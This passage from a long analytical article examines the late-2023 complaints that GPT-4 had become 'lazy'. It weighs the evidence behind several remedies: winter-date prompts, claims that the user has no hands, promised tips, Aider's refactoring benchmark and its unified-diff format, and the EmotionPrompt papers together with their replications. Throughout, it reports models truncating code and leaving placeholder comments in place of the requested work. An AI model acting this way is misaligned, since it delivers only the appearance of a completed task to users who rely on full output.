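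Changing the date by one day switched a median of 4.3% of answers between right and wrong. Changing how many requests the computer processed together, without changing the prompt, switched 4.2%. Much of the date's effect may therefore be the same kind of disturbance, unrelated to the date's meaning.

There is one hint that winter dates can matter. In Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, January dates shifted next-token probabilities five times as much as a typical date did, measured against a mid-July baseline. Dates in mid-December 2024 were also among the most disruptive. For two other models, the year mattered more than the month. These shifts don't measure effort, however, and none of the dates from 2024 to 2026 that Zahran and colleagues scored significantly reduced any model's accuracy compared with the baseline.

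### From one request to the complaints

Lynch's numbers support the claim that a date changed the length of answers to one coding request. The winter-break hypothesis is the much larger claim that the date caused the incomplete answers people were getting from ChatGPT on all sorts of tasks. Collecting another thousand answers to Lynch's request would strengthen the evidence for the first claim but not for the second.

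Krishnan posted his list of failures on 28 November, and Mollick was already testing the complaint that month, but Lynch did not try a November date. Blaming the calendar for short answers would therefore require evidence that a November date also shortens them, or that the early complaints had a different cause.

The small size of the effect is also a problem, though not a conclusive one. Hardly anyone would notice five or six lines missing from a long program, whereas users complained about templates and about tables that stopped after three lines. But the same average gap of about 212 characters would appear if one December answer in ten were half its usual length and the rest didn't change, and users would certainly notice those short answers. The shape of the distribution, which Arawjo raised as an objection to the t-test, matters more for this question, because the two averages alone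 can't show whether every answer was slightly shorter or a few were much shorter.

Lynch also did not test the workaround in the form most people could use. He set the date in the system prompt, whereas a ChatGPT user who types "It is May" leaves OpenAI's date in place. The model then has two conflicting dates and may well use OpenAI's.

A change in the model would explain the complaints without the season playing any part. Semafor pointed out that researchers at Stanford and Berkeley had seen the abilities of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 change substantially over three months. Some experts thought routine further training had had larger effects than expected. OpenAI had installed a new version of GPT-4 on 11 November, less than three weeks before Krishnan's post.

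If December caused the laziness, answers should have recovered in January, even from an unchanged model. But OpenAI released a new model before Altman claimed in early February that the laziness had largely gone, so any improvement users saw by then could have come from either the new model or the end of December.

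## Telling the model that the user has no hands

Unlike a false date, a claim to have no hands gives the model a practical reason to write more code, since the user couldn't type the lines that a placeholder stands for. According to Inc. Arabia's *ChatGPT Is Showing Signs of Laziness*, some people on Reddit got longer answers by telling ChatGPT that they had no fingers or that coding hurt their eyesight.

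Asking for complete code in plain words did not always work. In *Prompts to stop abbreviations in code?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user reported failing with countless rewordings, with repeating the request at the places where the model kept abbreviating, and with pasting the abbreviations back with an instruction to avoid them. The model mostly abbreviated passages it labeled as unchanged, but it had often changed them, so filling these gaps with the old code could produce a program with incompatible parts.

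In his standing instructions to ChatGPT, the programmer Mahad Kalam banned phrases such as "add your code here" and warned that the code would go straight into a live service, where omissions would cause errors for users. He then added "Assume the user has no fingers and write the full script" and promised a $200 tip. If these instructions produced complete code, the ban on placeholders alone could have been enough.

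### Counting the missing code

Paul Gauthier published a test of a similar mixture on 21 December 2023, in Aider's *Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo 3X less lazy*. Gauthier created aider, a program that sends a programmer's files to a language model and writes the model's edits back into them. A placeholder comment can do more harm in aider than in a chat window, because aider may overwrite working code with it.

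Gauthier already had a benchmark of 133 exercises from the teaching site Exercism, but most were small, and GPT-4 Turbo was typically lazy on only two or three of them. Those had the most code and involved refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does. He therefore wrote a script that searched nine popular open-source Python projects for longer refactoring tasks, and it found 89.

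Each task involves a method, a function inside a larger unit of code called a class. The model has to move the method out of the class, make it an independent function with the same name, and update the lines that call it. Gauthier chose methods that need almost no changes when they move, so the work is close to cutting and pasting. The code is already in the prompt, so if the model leaves half of it out, lack of knowledge is unlikely to be the reason.

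To detect omissions, the test converts the code into a syntax tree, a diagram of its grammatical structure, and counts the nodes. In the line `return price * quantity`, for example, the return statement, the multiplication and the two names each have a node. Comments have none, because Python discards them when it reads a program. Suppose a method has 150 nodes, and the model copies the first 40, then writes "rest of the method here" as a comment. The new function has 40 nodes, however long the comment is. A character count, like the one Lynch used, could miss the omission if the comment were long enough.

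An answer passes if it meets four conditions:

- The edited file is still valid Python.
- The method now exists as an independent function.
- That function has about as many nodes as the original method.
- The class is still in the file and has shrunk by about the same number of nodes.

The last condition catches a model that moves the method correctly but drops other parts of the class. None of the four conditions shows that the code works. For example, replacing a plus sign with a minus sign leaves the number of nodes unchanged. Gauthier described the test as a basic check rather than a rigorous one. This limitation matters less for complaints about laziness than it would elsewhere, since users complained mainly about missing code.

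### The effect of the edit format

Gauthier's largest improvement came from changing how the model had to write its edits. Aider's older format, the search/replace block, gives the lines to find and then the lines to put in their place. The new one was the unified diff, a common way of showing changes to code:

```
 def greet():
-    print("Good morning")
+    print("Good evening")
```

The minus sign marks a line to remove and the plus sign a line to add. The first line starts with a space, so it stays as it is. Unified diffs normally include line numbers, but GPT-4 handled those badly, so Gauthier told the model to leave them out. Aider finds where to make the change by searching the file for the lines marked with a space or a minus sign.

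With the older format, GPT-4 Turbo passed 20% of the tasks and wrote lazy comments in 12 tasks. With unified diffs, it passed 61% and wrote lazy comments in four. Both formats give aider the same information, so only the form of the answer and the accompanying instructions had changed.

Less laziness explains only part of the gain. The number of tasks passed rose by 36, from 18 to 54. Only 12 tasks had lazy comments in the older format, so at least 24 of the newly passed tasks had failed for some other reason. The model may have left out code without a comment, or aider may have failed to apply the edit. Aider's *GPT code editing benchmarks*, an earlier report, warned that a model can fail by writing the wrong code or by formatting the edit badly, and that changing the format often affects both.

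The "3X less lazy" in Gauthier's title refers to the fall from 12 tasks with lazy comments to four. That fall is less certain than the rise in the score from 18 passes to 54, which is far too large to be luck. If both formats were equally prone to lazy comments, a difference as large as the fall would occur by chance between 1% and 8% of the time, depending on how many tasks had such comments in both formats.

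Gauthier also tested the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which predates the complaints. Unified diffs raised its score from 26% to 59%, so the benefit wasn't limited to the model that users were calling lazy. The longest files were too long for the June version to process, which made 28% of the tasks impossible. It passed about 82% of the remaining tasks with unified diffs, while the newer model passed 61% of all 89. The longest files were probably also the hardest, so this comparison favors the June version, but it fits users' impression that GPT-4 had become less thorough.

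Gauthier guessed that unified diffs encourage rigour because rigid programs usually read them. A program that applies edits can't interpret a note like "add logic here" as a person could, so a model that has learned to write diffs may be less likely to leave such notes.

His own results complicate this explanation. He had also asked for edits as function calls, a structured output format that OpenAI designed for programs to read, and GPT-4 wrote worse code that way. He blamed the extra symbols needed to fit code into that structure, which often led to invalid code. Writing for a program is evidently not enough if the format is awkward. Unified diffs are also very common in the text that models learn from, so familiarity alone might explain the gain.

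Aider's new format also came with different instructions, which encouraged the model to rewrite whole blocks, such as a complete function, instead of changing scattered lines. Without this encouragement, editing errors rose by 30% to 50%. Asking the model to rewrite a whole function is close to asking for complete code, so some of the reduction in laziness may be due to the instruction rather than the format.

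### Adding the appeal

Gauthier then tried the users' remedies by telling the model in a prompt that the user was blind, had no hands, would tip $2,000 and feared truncated code. The scores got worse in both formats. He had also tried prompts about being tireless and diligent, but unified diffs worked much better.

Gauthier reports that both scores fell, but not by how much. If the appeal had no effect, both would fall by luck about one time in four, so the result is weak evidence that the appeal did harm. A large benefit to the score is unlikely, however. If the appeal had raised the true pass rate by 10 percentage points in each format, both scores would have fallen only about one time in 200, and with a 5-point rise, about one time in 20. These calculations assume that Gauthier ran each version once and that the tasks are independent.

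A benefit to completeness is harder to rule out, because the score also counts edits that aider could not apply. If the appeal had halved the number of tasks with lazy comments, from 12 to six, but caused ten more edits to fail, the score would have dropped even though the model had become less lazy. This is plausible, since a longer edit has more lines that must match the file. The number of lazy comments with the appeal would help settle this, but Gauthier's text gives that number only for the runs without the appeal.

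Gauthier tested the four appeals together, so the result can't be attributed to the missing hands or the tip alone. A helpful sentence could have been cancelled out by a harmful one. For instance, saying that the user is blind might suggest that they want a spoken-style explanation, which is no use to a program that takes edits as input. Testing every combination of the four sentences would take 16 versions of the prompt, or 1,424 answers for each format. Each sentence would appear in half of the versions, so 712 answers with it could be compared with 712 without it. The test would also need a version with a neutral sentence.

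The setting may also have made the prompt less effective. In a chat window, the user copies the code by hand, so saying they can't gives the model new information. In aider, the model was already writing edits for a program to apply, so the user didn't have to copy anything. The prompt might work better in ordinary chats, where most people used it.

Gauthier designed the benchmark, the winning format and aider, the program that used both, and he chose the format after trying many others. Picking the best of many attempts favours lucky scores, as with Woolf's 100 combinations. But with 89 tasks, even the luckiest of 100 equally good formats would typically score only about 10 to 13 points above its true level, and this format gained 41. He had little reason to want the appeals to fail, because a sentence that worked would have been an easy way to improve aider.

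### OpenAI's less lazy model

On 25 January 2024, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4 Turbo to developers. In *New embedding models and API updates* (2024), the company said this version would complete tasks such as writing code "more thoroughly" than the November version and was meant to reduce cases of laziness. The announcement gave benchmark scores for two other new models but no measurement of laziness for this one.

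Gauthier ran his benchmark on the January version and reached the opposite conclusion in Aider's *The January GPT-4 Turbo is lazier than the last version*. His results were more mixed than the title, though, as the January version did worse than the November one with unified diffs but better with the older search/replace format. He based his conclusion on unified diffs, where both versions scored best, which was reasonable for people who used aider.

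The table combines percentages from his articles with those on Aider's *Refactoring leaderboard*, which he last updated in April 2025.

| GPT-4 version | Search/replace | Unified diffs |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 26% | 59% |
| November 2023 | 20% | 61%, later 50.6% |
| January 2024 | Better than November | 33.7% |
| April 2024 | 21.4% | 34.1% |

The November version scored 61% with unified diffs in the original article and 50.6% on the leaderboard, a difference of nine tasks. The leaderboard includes no explanation. Gauthier may have changed aider in the meantime, or the model's answers may have varied. A 10-point difference between two runs on this benchmark therefore need not mean that one model is lazier than another.

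The January version scored 17 points below even the lower of these figures, a gap of about 2.3 standard errors. Badly formatted edits don't seem to be the reason, since the January version used the edit format correctly in 47.2% of cases, compared with 39.3% for the November version, according to the leaderboard. One would expect a lazier model to finish fewer tasks, but mistakes in the code could have the same effect.

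OpenAI may still have been right about the requests it had in mind. Most people who ask for code don't ask for edits to a large file as a diff, and in aider's other format the new version was an improvement. Altman's claim in early February that ChatGPT should now be much less lazy is harder to compare with these results, because Gauthier tested the model OpenAI sold to developers, not the chatbot.

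The next version, GPT-4 Turbo with Vision, did no better. Gauthier reported a score of 34% in Aider's *GPT-4 Turbo with Vision is a step backwards for coding* (9 April 2024) and called the model the laziest of the GPT-4 Turbo models "by a significant margin". The leaderboard doesn't support that margin, since the January version scored 33.7%. On the 133 Exercism exercises, the April version scored 62% and the earlier GPT-4 models 63% to 66%, a difference Gauthier thought was probably insignificant. The weakness was much more apparent when the model had to write long stretches of code than on small problems. It also appeared in spring, which the winter-break hypothesis would not predict.

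Later models made the choice of format less important. Anthropic's October 2024 upgrade of Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 92.1% of the tasks with the search/replace format, compared with 20% for GPT-4 Turbo. By 2026, researchers were setting harder problems. *CodeTaste*, by Thillen, Mündler and colleagues, found that coding agents, which can work through a task in many steps, could carry out well-specified refactorings but struggled to identify on their own the ones a human programmer would choose.

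## Telling the model that a career depends on the answer

Gauthier's appeal lowered aider's scores, but Li, Wang and colleagues reported that emotional sentences helped in a much larger experiment. For *Large Language Models Understand and Can Be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli* (2023), they wrote 11 sentences, including the best known, "This is very important to my career", and added them one at a time to the prompts for 45 tasks, a method they called EmotionPrompt. They tested six models, from the small Flan-T5-Large to GPT-4. They reported that scores improved by 8.00% on one set of tasks and 115% on another, and that people rated GPT-4's open-ended answers 10.9% higher.

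The researchers were not studying laziness, and most of their tasks, such as adding 22 and 10 or finding the first letter of "cat", are so simple that a lazy answer is hardly possible. The open-ended answers, which people rated, are closer to the kind users were complaining about.

### Eleven sentences, not all of them emotional

The table gives the gist of each sentence, in the researchers' order.

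| Number | What the user tells the model |
|---|---|
| 1 | Write your answer and give a confidence score from 0 to 1 |
| 2 | This is very important to my career |
| 3 | You'd better be sure |
| 4 | Are you sure? |
| 5 | Is that your final answer? Another look might be worthwhile |
| 6 | Give your answer, a confidence score and brief reasons; my career depends on this |
| 7 | Is that your final answer? Believe in your abilities |
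| 8 | Challenges are opportunities for growth |
| 9 | Stay focused, and you will achieve great things |
| 10 | Take pride in your work |
| 11 | Progress comes one step at a time |

Li and colleagues based these sentences on psychological theories, such as the idea that people try harder when they believe in their own abilities. But the first sentence is hardly emotional, since it only tells the model to give an answer and a confidence score. The sixth combines a plea about a career with requests for a confidence score and for reasons, so an improvement could come from any of the three.

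On its own, the career sentence was the best of the 11 on the easier set of tasks but did poorly on the harder set, where the sixth sentence did best. The sixth sentence's request for reasons may have helped by making the model work through the problem, but only if the model wrote its reasons before its answer, because it can't revise an answer it has already written.

The researchers also tried 15 combinations of two or three sentences on ChatGPT (here GPT-3.5 Turbo), using seven tasks, and concluded that more emotional sentences generally lead to better performance. In their results, though, higher scores seem to depend on whether the combination included a request for a confidence score. The sentences averaged 74.0% when used individually. Eight of the nine combinations with such a request beat that average, and none of the six without one did. The nine averaged 75.3% and the six averaged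 69.5%. About half of this gap comes from a single task with only 25 questions, so its size is uncertain.

One possible reason is that both requests for a confidence score also tell the model to give its answer. Without that instruction, a model may respond to the added sentence and neglect the task. Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024), in *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, left "Are you sure?" out of their own later test because models tended to reply to that question instead of solving the problem.

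### Where 8% and 115% come from

The easier set, Instruction Induction, has 24 tasks, such as making a word plural or translating it, and Li and colleagues scored them by accuracy. The harder set has 21 tasks, such as spotting logical fallacies, from a large collection called BIG-Bench. On this set, random guessing scores 0, a human expert scores 100, and a model that does worse than guessing gets a negative score.

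The researchers ran both sets with prompts written by people and with prompts written by a language model. They also ran Instruction Induction with five solved examples in each prompt. The table gives the average scores across the six models and the percentage gains calculated from them.

| Tasks and prompts | No added sentence | Average sentence | Best sentence | Gain, average | Gain, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
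| Instruction Induction, human prompts | 51.65 | 51.98 | 55.24 | 0.6% | 7.0% |
| Instruction Induction, machine prompts | 48.75 | 48.84 | 52.35 | 0.2% | 7.4% |
| With examples, human prompts | 47.97 | 50.02 | 52.40 | 4.3% | 9.2% |
| With examples, machine prompts | 46.68 | 48.41 | 50.62 | 3.7% | 8.4% |
| BIG-Bench, human prompts | 10.16 | 10.61 | 11.92 | 4.4% | 17% |
| BIG-Bench, machine prompts | 2.39 | 5.20 | 7.47 | 118% | 213% |

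The headline figures match the averages of the last column. For Instruction Induction,

(7.0 + 7.4 + 9.2 + 8.4) ÷ 4 = 8.0%,

and for BIG-Bench,

(17 + 213) ÷ 2 = 115%.

Almost all of the 115% therefore comes from the machine-written prompts, which were very weak. Without an emotional sentence, they scored 2.39, while the human-written prompts scored 10.16. Even the best emotional sentence raised the machine-written prompts only to 7.47. Someone who can write a clear instruction has more to gain from doing that than from adding an emotional sentence.

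These prompts are surprisingly weak. Li and colleagues took the method for producing them from *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues, 2022). A language model reads a few examples of a task and proposes several instructions that might fit them, and the method keeps the one that scores best. With InstructGPT, an older OpenAI model, Zhou and colleagues found that such instructions matched or beat human-written ones on 17 of the same 21 BIG-Bench tasks. But an instruction that works best on one model may do badly on another, which might explain the low starting point.

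Percentages are also a poor way to describe changes on a scale where 0 means guessing and 100 is the maximum. Vicuna, one of the open models, rose from 0.03 to 4.26 with machine-written prompts, a gain of 14,100%, but it was still close to guessing. Llama 2 started at −0.16, so its improvement can't be sensibly expressed as a percentage. The average gain was 1.76 points with human-written prompts and 5.08 points with machine-written ones.

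The 213% may still reflect a real effect. ChatGPT and GPT-4 account for three quarters of it, and GPT-4's score more than doubled, from 6.70 to 14.67, even with the average added sentence. An added sentence might help with a confusing prompt, for instance by making it clearer that the model should answer a question. That would be useful, but it wouldn't mean that a well-written request needs a plea.

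### The best sentence and the average one

Both headline figures use the best of the 11 sentences. Choosing that sentence after seeing the scores gives it the same advantage that the best of Woolf's 100 combinations had. On Instruction Induction with human-written prompts and no examples, the best sentence gained 3.59 points and the average sentence gained 0.33, so more than nine tenths of the reported improvement depends on choosing the best sentence.

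How much of this could be luck depends on how Li and colleagues picked it, and their description leaves open whether they chose one sentence for each model or a different one for each task. Suppose that added sentences have no systematic effect and merely push each task's score up or down at random, with a standard deviation of 3 points. The best of 11 such sentences will typically land about 1.59 standard deviations above the average. If the researchers picked a winner separately for every task, luck alone would raise the overall score by

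1.59 × 3 ≈ 4.8 points.

If they picked one sentence per model, ups and downs on the 24 tasks would partly cancel, and the winner would gain only

1.59 × 3 ÷ √24 ≈ 1.0 point.

The gap between the best and average sentences was 3.3 points. The researchers could have tested how much of that gap was due to chance by choosing the best sentence on half of the questions and scoring it on the other half.

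Vaugrante and colleagues accused the researchers of cherry-picking and recalculated the gains with the average sentence. They got 4.42% on BIG-Bench and 2.58% across all the benchmarks. The first figure covers only the human-written prompts, and the second apparently does too, because it matches the sum of the three averages for those prompts:

112.61 ÷ 109.78 ≈ 1.0258.

This sum adds accuracy scores to scores on the BIG-Bench scale, which are so much lower that they have little effect on the total. Any reasonable way of combining the three results still gives a gain of a few percent. Vaugrante and colleagues tested the sentences on newer models and found no significant improvement.

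The accusation is only partly fair. Li and colleagues printed the averages next to the best scores, and in one passage they compared the average gains of 0.33 and 2.05 points. But their abstract, where most readers probably found the numbers, gives 8.00% and 115% without mentioning that both depend on the best sentence. The paper also claims a consistent improvement on all the models, but Flan-T5's score on BIG-Bench fell from 4.66 to 4.00 even with the best sentence.

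Users complaining of laziness were mostly using GPT-4, and adding one of the tested sentences didn't reliably help that model on average. With human-written prompts and no examples, it lowered average accuracy on Instruction Induction from 80.75% to 78.96%. With examples in the prompt, it raised accuracy from 82.13% to 84.12%. It also raised the average BIG-Bench score from 22.69 to 23.87.

Changes this small may reflect the form of an answer more than its quality. When Li and colleagues also tried adding "Let's think step by step", a sentence that often helps with harder problems, GPT-4's accuracy on Instruction Induction fell from 80.75% to 59.72%. The benchmark includes tasks as simple as making words plural, so GPT-4 probably still answered correctly but at greater length, and the automatic scoring failed to recognise some of the correct answers. Vaugrante and colleagues complain that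 the paper doesn't explain how the researchers checked answers, so readers can't tell whether a confidence score or a reassuring remark could lower a model's measured accuracy in the same way.

The same team, with one new member, later repeated the test on Llama 2, ChatGPT and GPT-4 with 21 sentences. In *The Good, The Bad, and Why*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) report that, on average, the sentences improved performance in all nine combinations of model and setting. If the added sentences had no effect, improvement in all nine would happen by chance once in 512 times. This is better evidence than the first paper's headline figures because it uses the average across sentences instead of selecting the best one.

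Still, the two papers report different scores for GPT-4 with no added sentence. On the same 24 Instruction Induction tasks, its accuracy was 80.75% in the first paper and 78.58% in the second. That 2.2-point difference is larger than the average sentence's effect in either paper, a loss of 1.8 points in the first and a gain of 1.6 in the second. On BIG-Bench, GPT-4's starting score fell from 22.69 to 17.50, while the average sentence added 1.2 points in one paper and 2.2 in the other. OpenAI may have updated the model in between, and a temperature of 0.7 adds some variation. An effect this small is hard to detect amid such changes, and nobody would notice it in a chat.

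### What people thought of the answers

Li and colleagues put 30 open-ended questions to GPT-4, once with the plain prompt and once with an emotional sentence added, and 106 people rated both answers from 1 to 5 for performance, truthfulness and responsibility. Ten questions invited common misconceptions, 15 touched on social prejudice or other sensitive subjects, and five asked for a poem or a summary. Ratings were 10.9% higher on average with the emotional sentence. According to the follow-up paper, which includes the same study, performance rose by 15%, and truthfulness and responsibility by 9% each.

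With 106 raters, the score of any one answer is quite precise. The ratings of the plain answers had standard deviations below 0.8, so the standard error of an average is at most

0.8 ÷ √106 ≈ 0.08.

But the raters judged only one answer to each prompt, and extra raters can't make up for the variation between GPT-4's answers.

Still, luck of this kind probably doesn't explain the overall result. The researchers report that the emotional prompt fell short on only two questions. If the prompt made no difference and each answer had an even chance of winning, a result at least this good would occur less than once in two million times. Unless the researchers selected the answers, the added sentences made GPT-4 write answers that people rated more highly.

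One reason may be that some of the emotional sentences asked for more. Asked whether all AIDS patients are unworthy of sympathy, GPT-4 rejected the idea in 75 words with the plain prompt. With the emotional one, it wrote about 240 words, including a confidence score of 1 and five numbered reasons. This was evidently the prompt that asks for reasons, so it combined an appeal with an instruction, as the message about missing fingers did.

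The rating scales favoured such answers. A 5 for performance required illustrative examples, which a short but complete answer may not have. For responsibility, a neutral answer got a 3, and higher marks required constructive guidance or humanitarian concern. An encouraging sentence in the prompt can easily lead to an uplifting answer, which scores higher on this scale whether or not the user wanted it. When GPT-4 was asked whether women should handle garbage sorting because men are careless, the emotional prompt led it to add that overcoming obstacles such as learning to recycle can contribute to personal success.

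Even if the researchers concealed which prompt had produced each answer, raters could sometimes have guessed. At least three of the published answers contain a confidence score. With an emotional sentence added to the prompt, a request for a poem about the moon produced one that mentions a career three times.

The published examples don't always support the researchers' praise, either. The researchers say the emotional prompt produced a more responsible depiction of both Western and Chinese culture, though the answer printed in the paper describes Western culture twice, in the same words, and never describes Chinese culture. This may be a copying error, but a reader can't check the claim against the example.

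Li and colleagues discuss the two failures. When asked what happens to someone who eats watermelon seeds, GPT-4 answered that this is "generally safe" with the plain prompt and "completely safe" with the emotional prompt. The researchers suggest that phrases like "You'd better be sure" lead the model to use definite language, which some readers like less. Such language could also make a wrong answer more convincing, which is a more serious problem than tone.

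The other failure is closer to the laziness users complain about. Asked how people view homosexuality, GPT-4 wrote about 180 words with the plain prompt and ended with a summary. With the emotional prompt, it wrote about 120 words, including a confidence score of 0.9, and no summary. Li and colleagues attribute this answer's lower ratings to its brevity, though they consider the essential content of both answers satisfactory. Because an emotional prompt can also shorten an answer, someone who wants a long answer would do better to ask for one.

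### True answers with nothing in them

The researchers claim that emotional sentences also make answers more truthful and more informative. They tested ChatGPT, Vicuna and Flan-T5 on *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a benchmark of 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions, such as what happens to someone who smashes a mirror. The benchmark counts an answer as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a model that replies "No comment" to every question is perfectly truthful. Lin and colleagues therefore also score whether an answer is informative, and a good model has to do well on both.

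Vicuna often gave uninformative answers when the prompt included the emotional sentences. The table shows the share of answers in Li and colleagues' tests that automatic judges, trained on human verdicts, rated true and the share they rated informative.

| Added sentence | ChatGPT true | ChatGPT informative | Vicuna true | Vicuna informative | Flan-T5 true | Flan-T5 informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
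| None | 75% | 53% | 77% | 32% | 54% | 42% |
| Confidence score | 61% | 94% | 12% | 0% | 26% | 14% |
| Career | 83% | 66% | 97% | 0% | 61% | 35% |
| You'd better be sure | 82% | 69% | 99% | 0% | 53% | 44% |
| Take another look | 87% | 62% | 100% | 0% | 46% | 48% |
| Average of all 11 | 80% | 68% | 82% | 5% | 54% | 38% |

When the user mentioned a career, 97% of Vicuna's answers were true but almost none were informative, so they were still lazy answers. With the plain prompt, 32% of answers were informative, a higher share than with any of the 11 sentences tested.

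The paper's text reports average improvements of 19% in truthfulness and 12% in informativeness, which are hard to reconcile with this table. The figures match only if they are percentage points and use the best sentence for each model, chosen separately for each measure. For informativeness, ChatGPT then gains 41 points, Vicuna loses 10 and Flan-T5 gains 6, for an average gain of 12. Averaged across sentences, truthfulness rises by about 3 points and informativeness falls by about 5.

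Choosing the best sentence separately for each measure also hides trade-offs between them. With the request for a confidence score, ChatGPT reached 94% for informativeness, but its truthfulness dropped from 75% to 61%. That request also includes an instruction to write an answer, which probably made ChatGPT less likely to avoid committing itself and so led to both more information and more mistakes. ChatGPT improved on both measures with most of the other sentences, including the career one. This is EmotionPrompt's best result in the test, but it holds for only one of the three models.

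### Looking for a mechanism

To find out why the sentences might work, Li and colleagues measured the importance of each word in the prompt. They used Flan-T5, a model small and open enough to inspect, and had it judge whether film reviews were positive or negative.

A model turns each word into a list of numbers. To measure a word's importance, the researchers calculated how strongly the output would react to slight changes in those numbers, known as the gradient, and used the gradient's overall size as the score. Words in the original instruction scored higher when certain sentences followed it. Positive words in the added sentences, such as "sure", "success" and "achievement", also scored highly. In a wider analysis of eight tasks, positive words made up more than half of the total importance on four.

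Li and colleagues concluded from this that emotional sentences improve the results by strengthening the model's representation of the original prompt. But importance in this sense shows only that the output is sensitive to a word, not that the word makes it more accurate. Suppose the word "success" makes Flan-T5 slightly more likely to call any review positive. That would correct some mistakes about positive reviews and create new ones about negative reviews. The word's importance would be high whether accuracy rose, fell or stayed the same.

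Flan-T5 is an awkward choice for explaining an improvement, because the added sentences lowered its average accuracy on Instruction Induction from 25.25% to 22.93%. The list of positive words also includes "confidence", which two of the sentences use only to request a confidence score. A better test would replace only "success" or "career" with a neutral word and check whether accuracy changes.

In their follow-up paper, Li and colleagues proposed a more ambitious explanation, by analogy with dopamine, which carries reward signals in the human brain. They averaged a Llama 2 model's internal representations of all the emotional sentences and converted the result back into text. This produced strings of nonsense, one of which begins "llamadoagneVerprisefunc". Adding such strings to prompts raised the scores of both Llama 2 and GPT-4. The researchers inferred that models have a "reward area"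 that helpful prompts activate, but they call this "only one possible explanation" and state that models have no emotions.

If nonsense works, a plea doesn't have to be readable to work, and the improvement may be another case of prompt sensitivity. Strings taken from the model's later layers worked better than those from earlier ones, which suggests that they kept something of the original sentences. But the researchers define the reward area as all prompts that improve performance, so the concept can't explain why any of them do.

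Other results in the same paper are hard to explain as effects of reward. When the researchers taunted ChatGPT with remarks like "Everyone else managed to do it; why can't you?", its average score on seven tasks rose from 0.67 to between 0.73 and 0.74. When they described blissful scenes, such as a surprise trip to a dream destination, its average on six tasks fell from 0.54 to between 0.34 and 0.43. Unrelated remarks about other people and animals, whether happy or sad, also lowered the average on those six tasks. It fell to 0.35 with a remark about a crying baby, 0.40 with one about a laughing child and 0.41 with one about a contented cat.

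Distraction would explain this better than mood, since the taunts are about the task, while the holiday, the baby and the cat have nothing to do with it. If so, a sentence about a career might help by drawing attention to the task, and a calm sentence that did the same would help as much. Li and colleagues concede in their first paper that studies of people suggest emotional appeals can change behaviour and attitudes but don't straightforwardly improve reasoning. A model that imitated people faithfully would therefore not get better at logic problems when told that somebody's job was at stake.

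## Later tests of emotion, threats and tone

In June 2024, Vaugrante and colleagues tested Li and colleagues' emotional sentences on six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Accuracy rose by 1% on average, with a p-value of .74, so chance could easily account for the gain.

The researchers picked 150 questions by hand from each of five collections of reasoning problems, because they had found many faulty questions in such collections. They asked every model each of the 750 questions with and without an emotional sentence, drawn at random from ten of the original 11. The models could reason as they liked but had to write their final answer after four hash signs. A program compared that answer with the correct one, GPT-4o judged the unclear cases, and the researchers double-checked by hand.

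Each version of the prompt produced 4,500 answers. If about 80% of them were correct, the margin of error for the difference between the versions is

1.96 × √(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 4,500) ≈ 1.7 percentage points.

A large average benefit is therefore very unlikely, but a gain of a point or two is still possible, roughly what the average sentence achieved in the original paper. The measured gain may also have been smaller than 1%. Telling the model to act as an expert also raised accuracy by 1% in a sample of the same size, but with a p-value of .21. Equal gains should have similar p-values, and the measured gain's p-value of .74 fits a gain of about 0.3 points better.

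In Li and colleagues' own results, the best sentence depended on the tasks. This weakens an objection they could make, that a random choice tests the average sentence and not the best one. The largest gain Vaugrante and colleagues found for any model on any collection was 8.7%, for the smaller of two Llama 3 models, with a p-value of .16. Chance could easily produce one gain of that size among 30 combinations.

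The test could detect some effects. Repeating the question in the prompt significantly improved the accuracy of both Llama 3 models, though not of the other four. On one of the five collections, however, scores were already nearly perfect, so no added sentence could have raised them much.

### Step-by-step prompts and newer models

"Let's think step by step" did no better than the emotional sentences, with an average change of 0%. An earlier study had reported an average improvement of about 36% from the same words. GPT-4o's answers grew from 531 characters to 931 on average, but its accuracy changed by only 0.01%, so judging the prompt by answer length would have been misleading.

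One reply is that newer models already reason step by step without being asked, so asking adds nothing. Vaugrante and colleagues suspect this, and GPT-4o's plain answers support it, since 531 characters is far more than a one-word answer needs. This explains GPT-3.5's results less well, because that model often answered without any reasoning. In a published example, it had to pick the alphabetically first state from a list and wrote "Alaska", although the list included Alabama. Reasoning could have prevented that mistake, yet asking for it didn't significantly improve GPT-3.5's overall accuracy either. GPT-3.5 did benefit more than GPT-4o, so the reply may be partly right.

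Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig (2026), in *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions*, compared an older and a newer model from each of three families. Each model wrote Python functions for 195 tasks, three times with each prompt. The researchers compared a plain prompt with four others, which added two solved examples, asked for step-by-step reasoning, combined that request with both correct and incorrect explanations, or asked the model to reason in code. The table, calculated from their results, shows the average change in the number of tasks solved compared with the plain prompt.

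| Addition to the prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Qwen2 | Qwen2.5 | Mistral 7B | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved examples | +8.3 | +2.3 | −4.0 | +1.7 | +7.3 | +9.3 |
| Step-by-step request | −1.0 | −1.7 | −2.3 | −1.0 | +6.7 | −3.0 |
| Right and wrong explanations | +6.7 | +7.7 | −3.7 | +4.7 | +4.3 | +9.7 |
| Reasoning in code | −6.0 | −2.7 | +0.3 | −1.3 | +5.3 | −3.3 |

Newer models benefit less from some prompt techniques and more from others. Solved examples helped GPT-4o less than GPT-3.5, but in the Qwen family, from the Chinese company Alibaba, they hurt the older model and slightly helped the newer one. Right and wrong explanations helped the newer model more in all three families. The step-by-step request helped the newer model less only in the family from the French company Mistral. That model is also about 17 times larger than the older one, so its age may not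 be the reason. Most of these changes amount to a handful of tasks, and some may be due to chance.

Rudyk and colleagues did not test emotional sentences, and the newest models they tested date from 2024. The closest prompt they tested was the step-by-step request, which also gives the model no new information about the task. It didn't help even the older GPT-3.5, which is further evidence against the idea that the request stopped working only because newer models reason without being asked.

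### Expressing a feeling before the question

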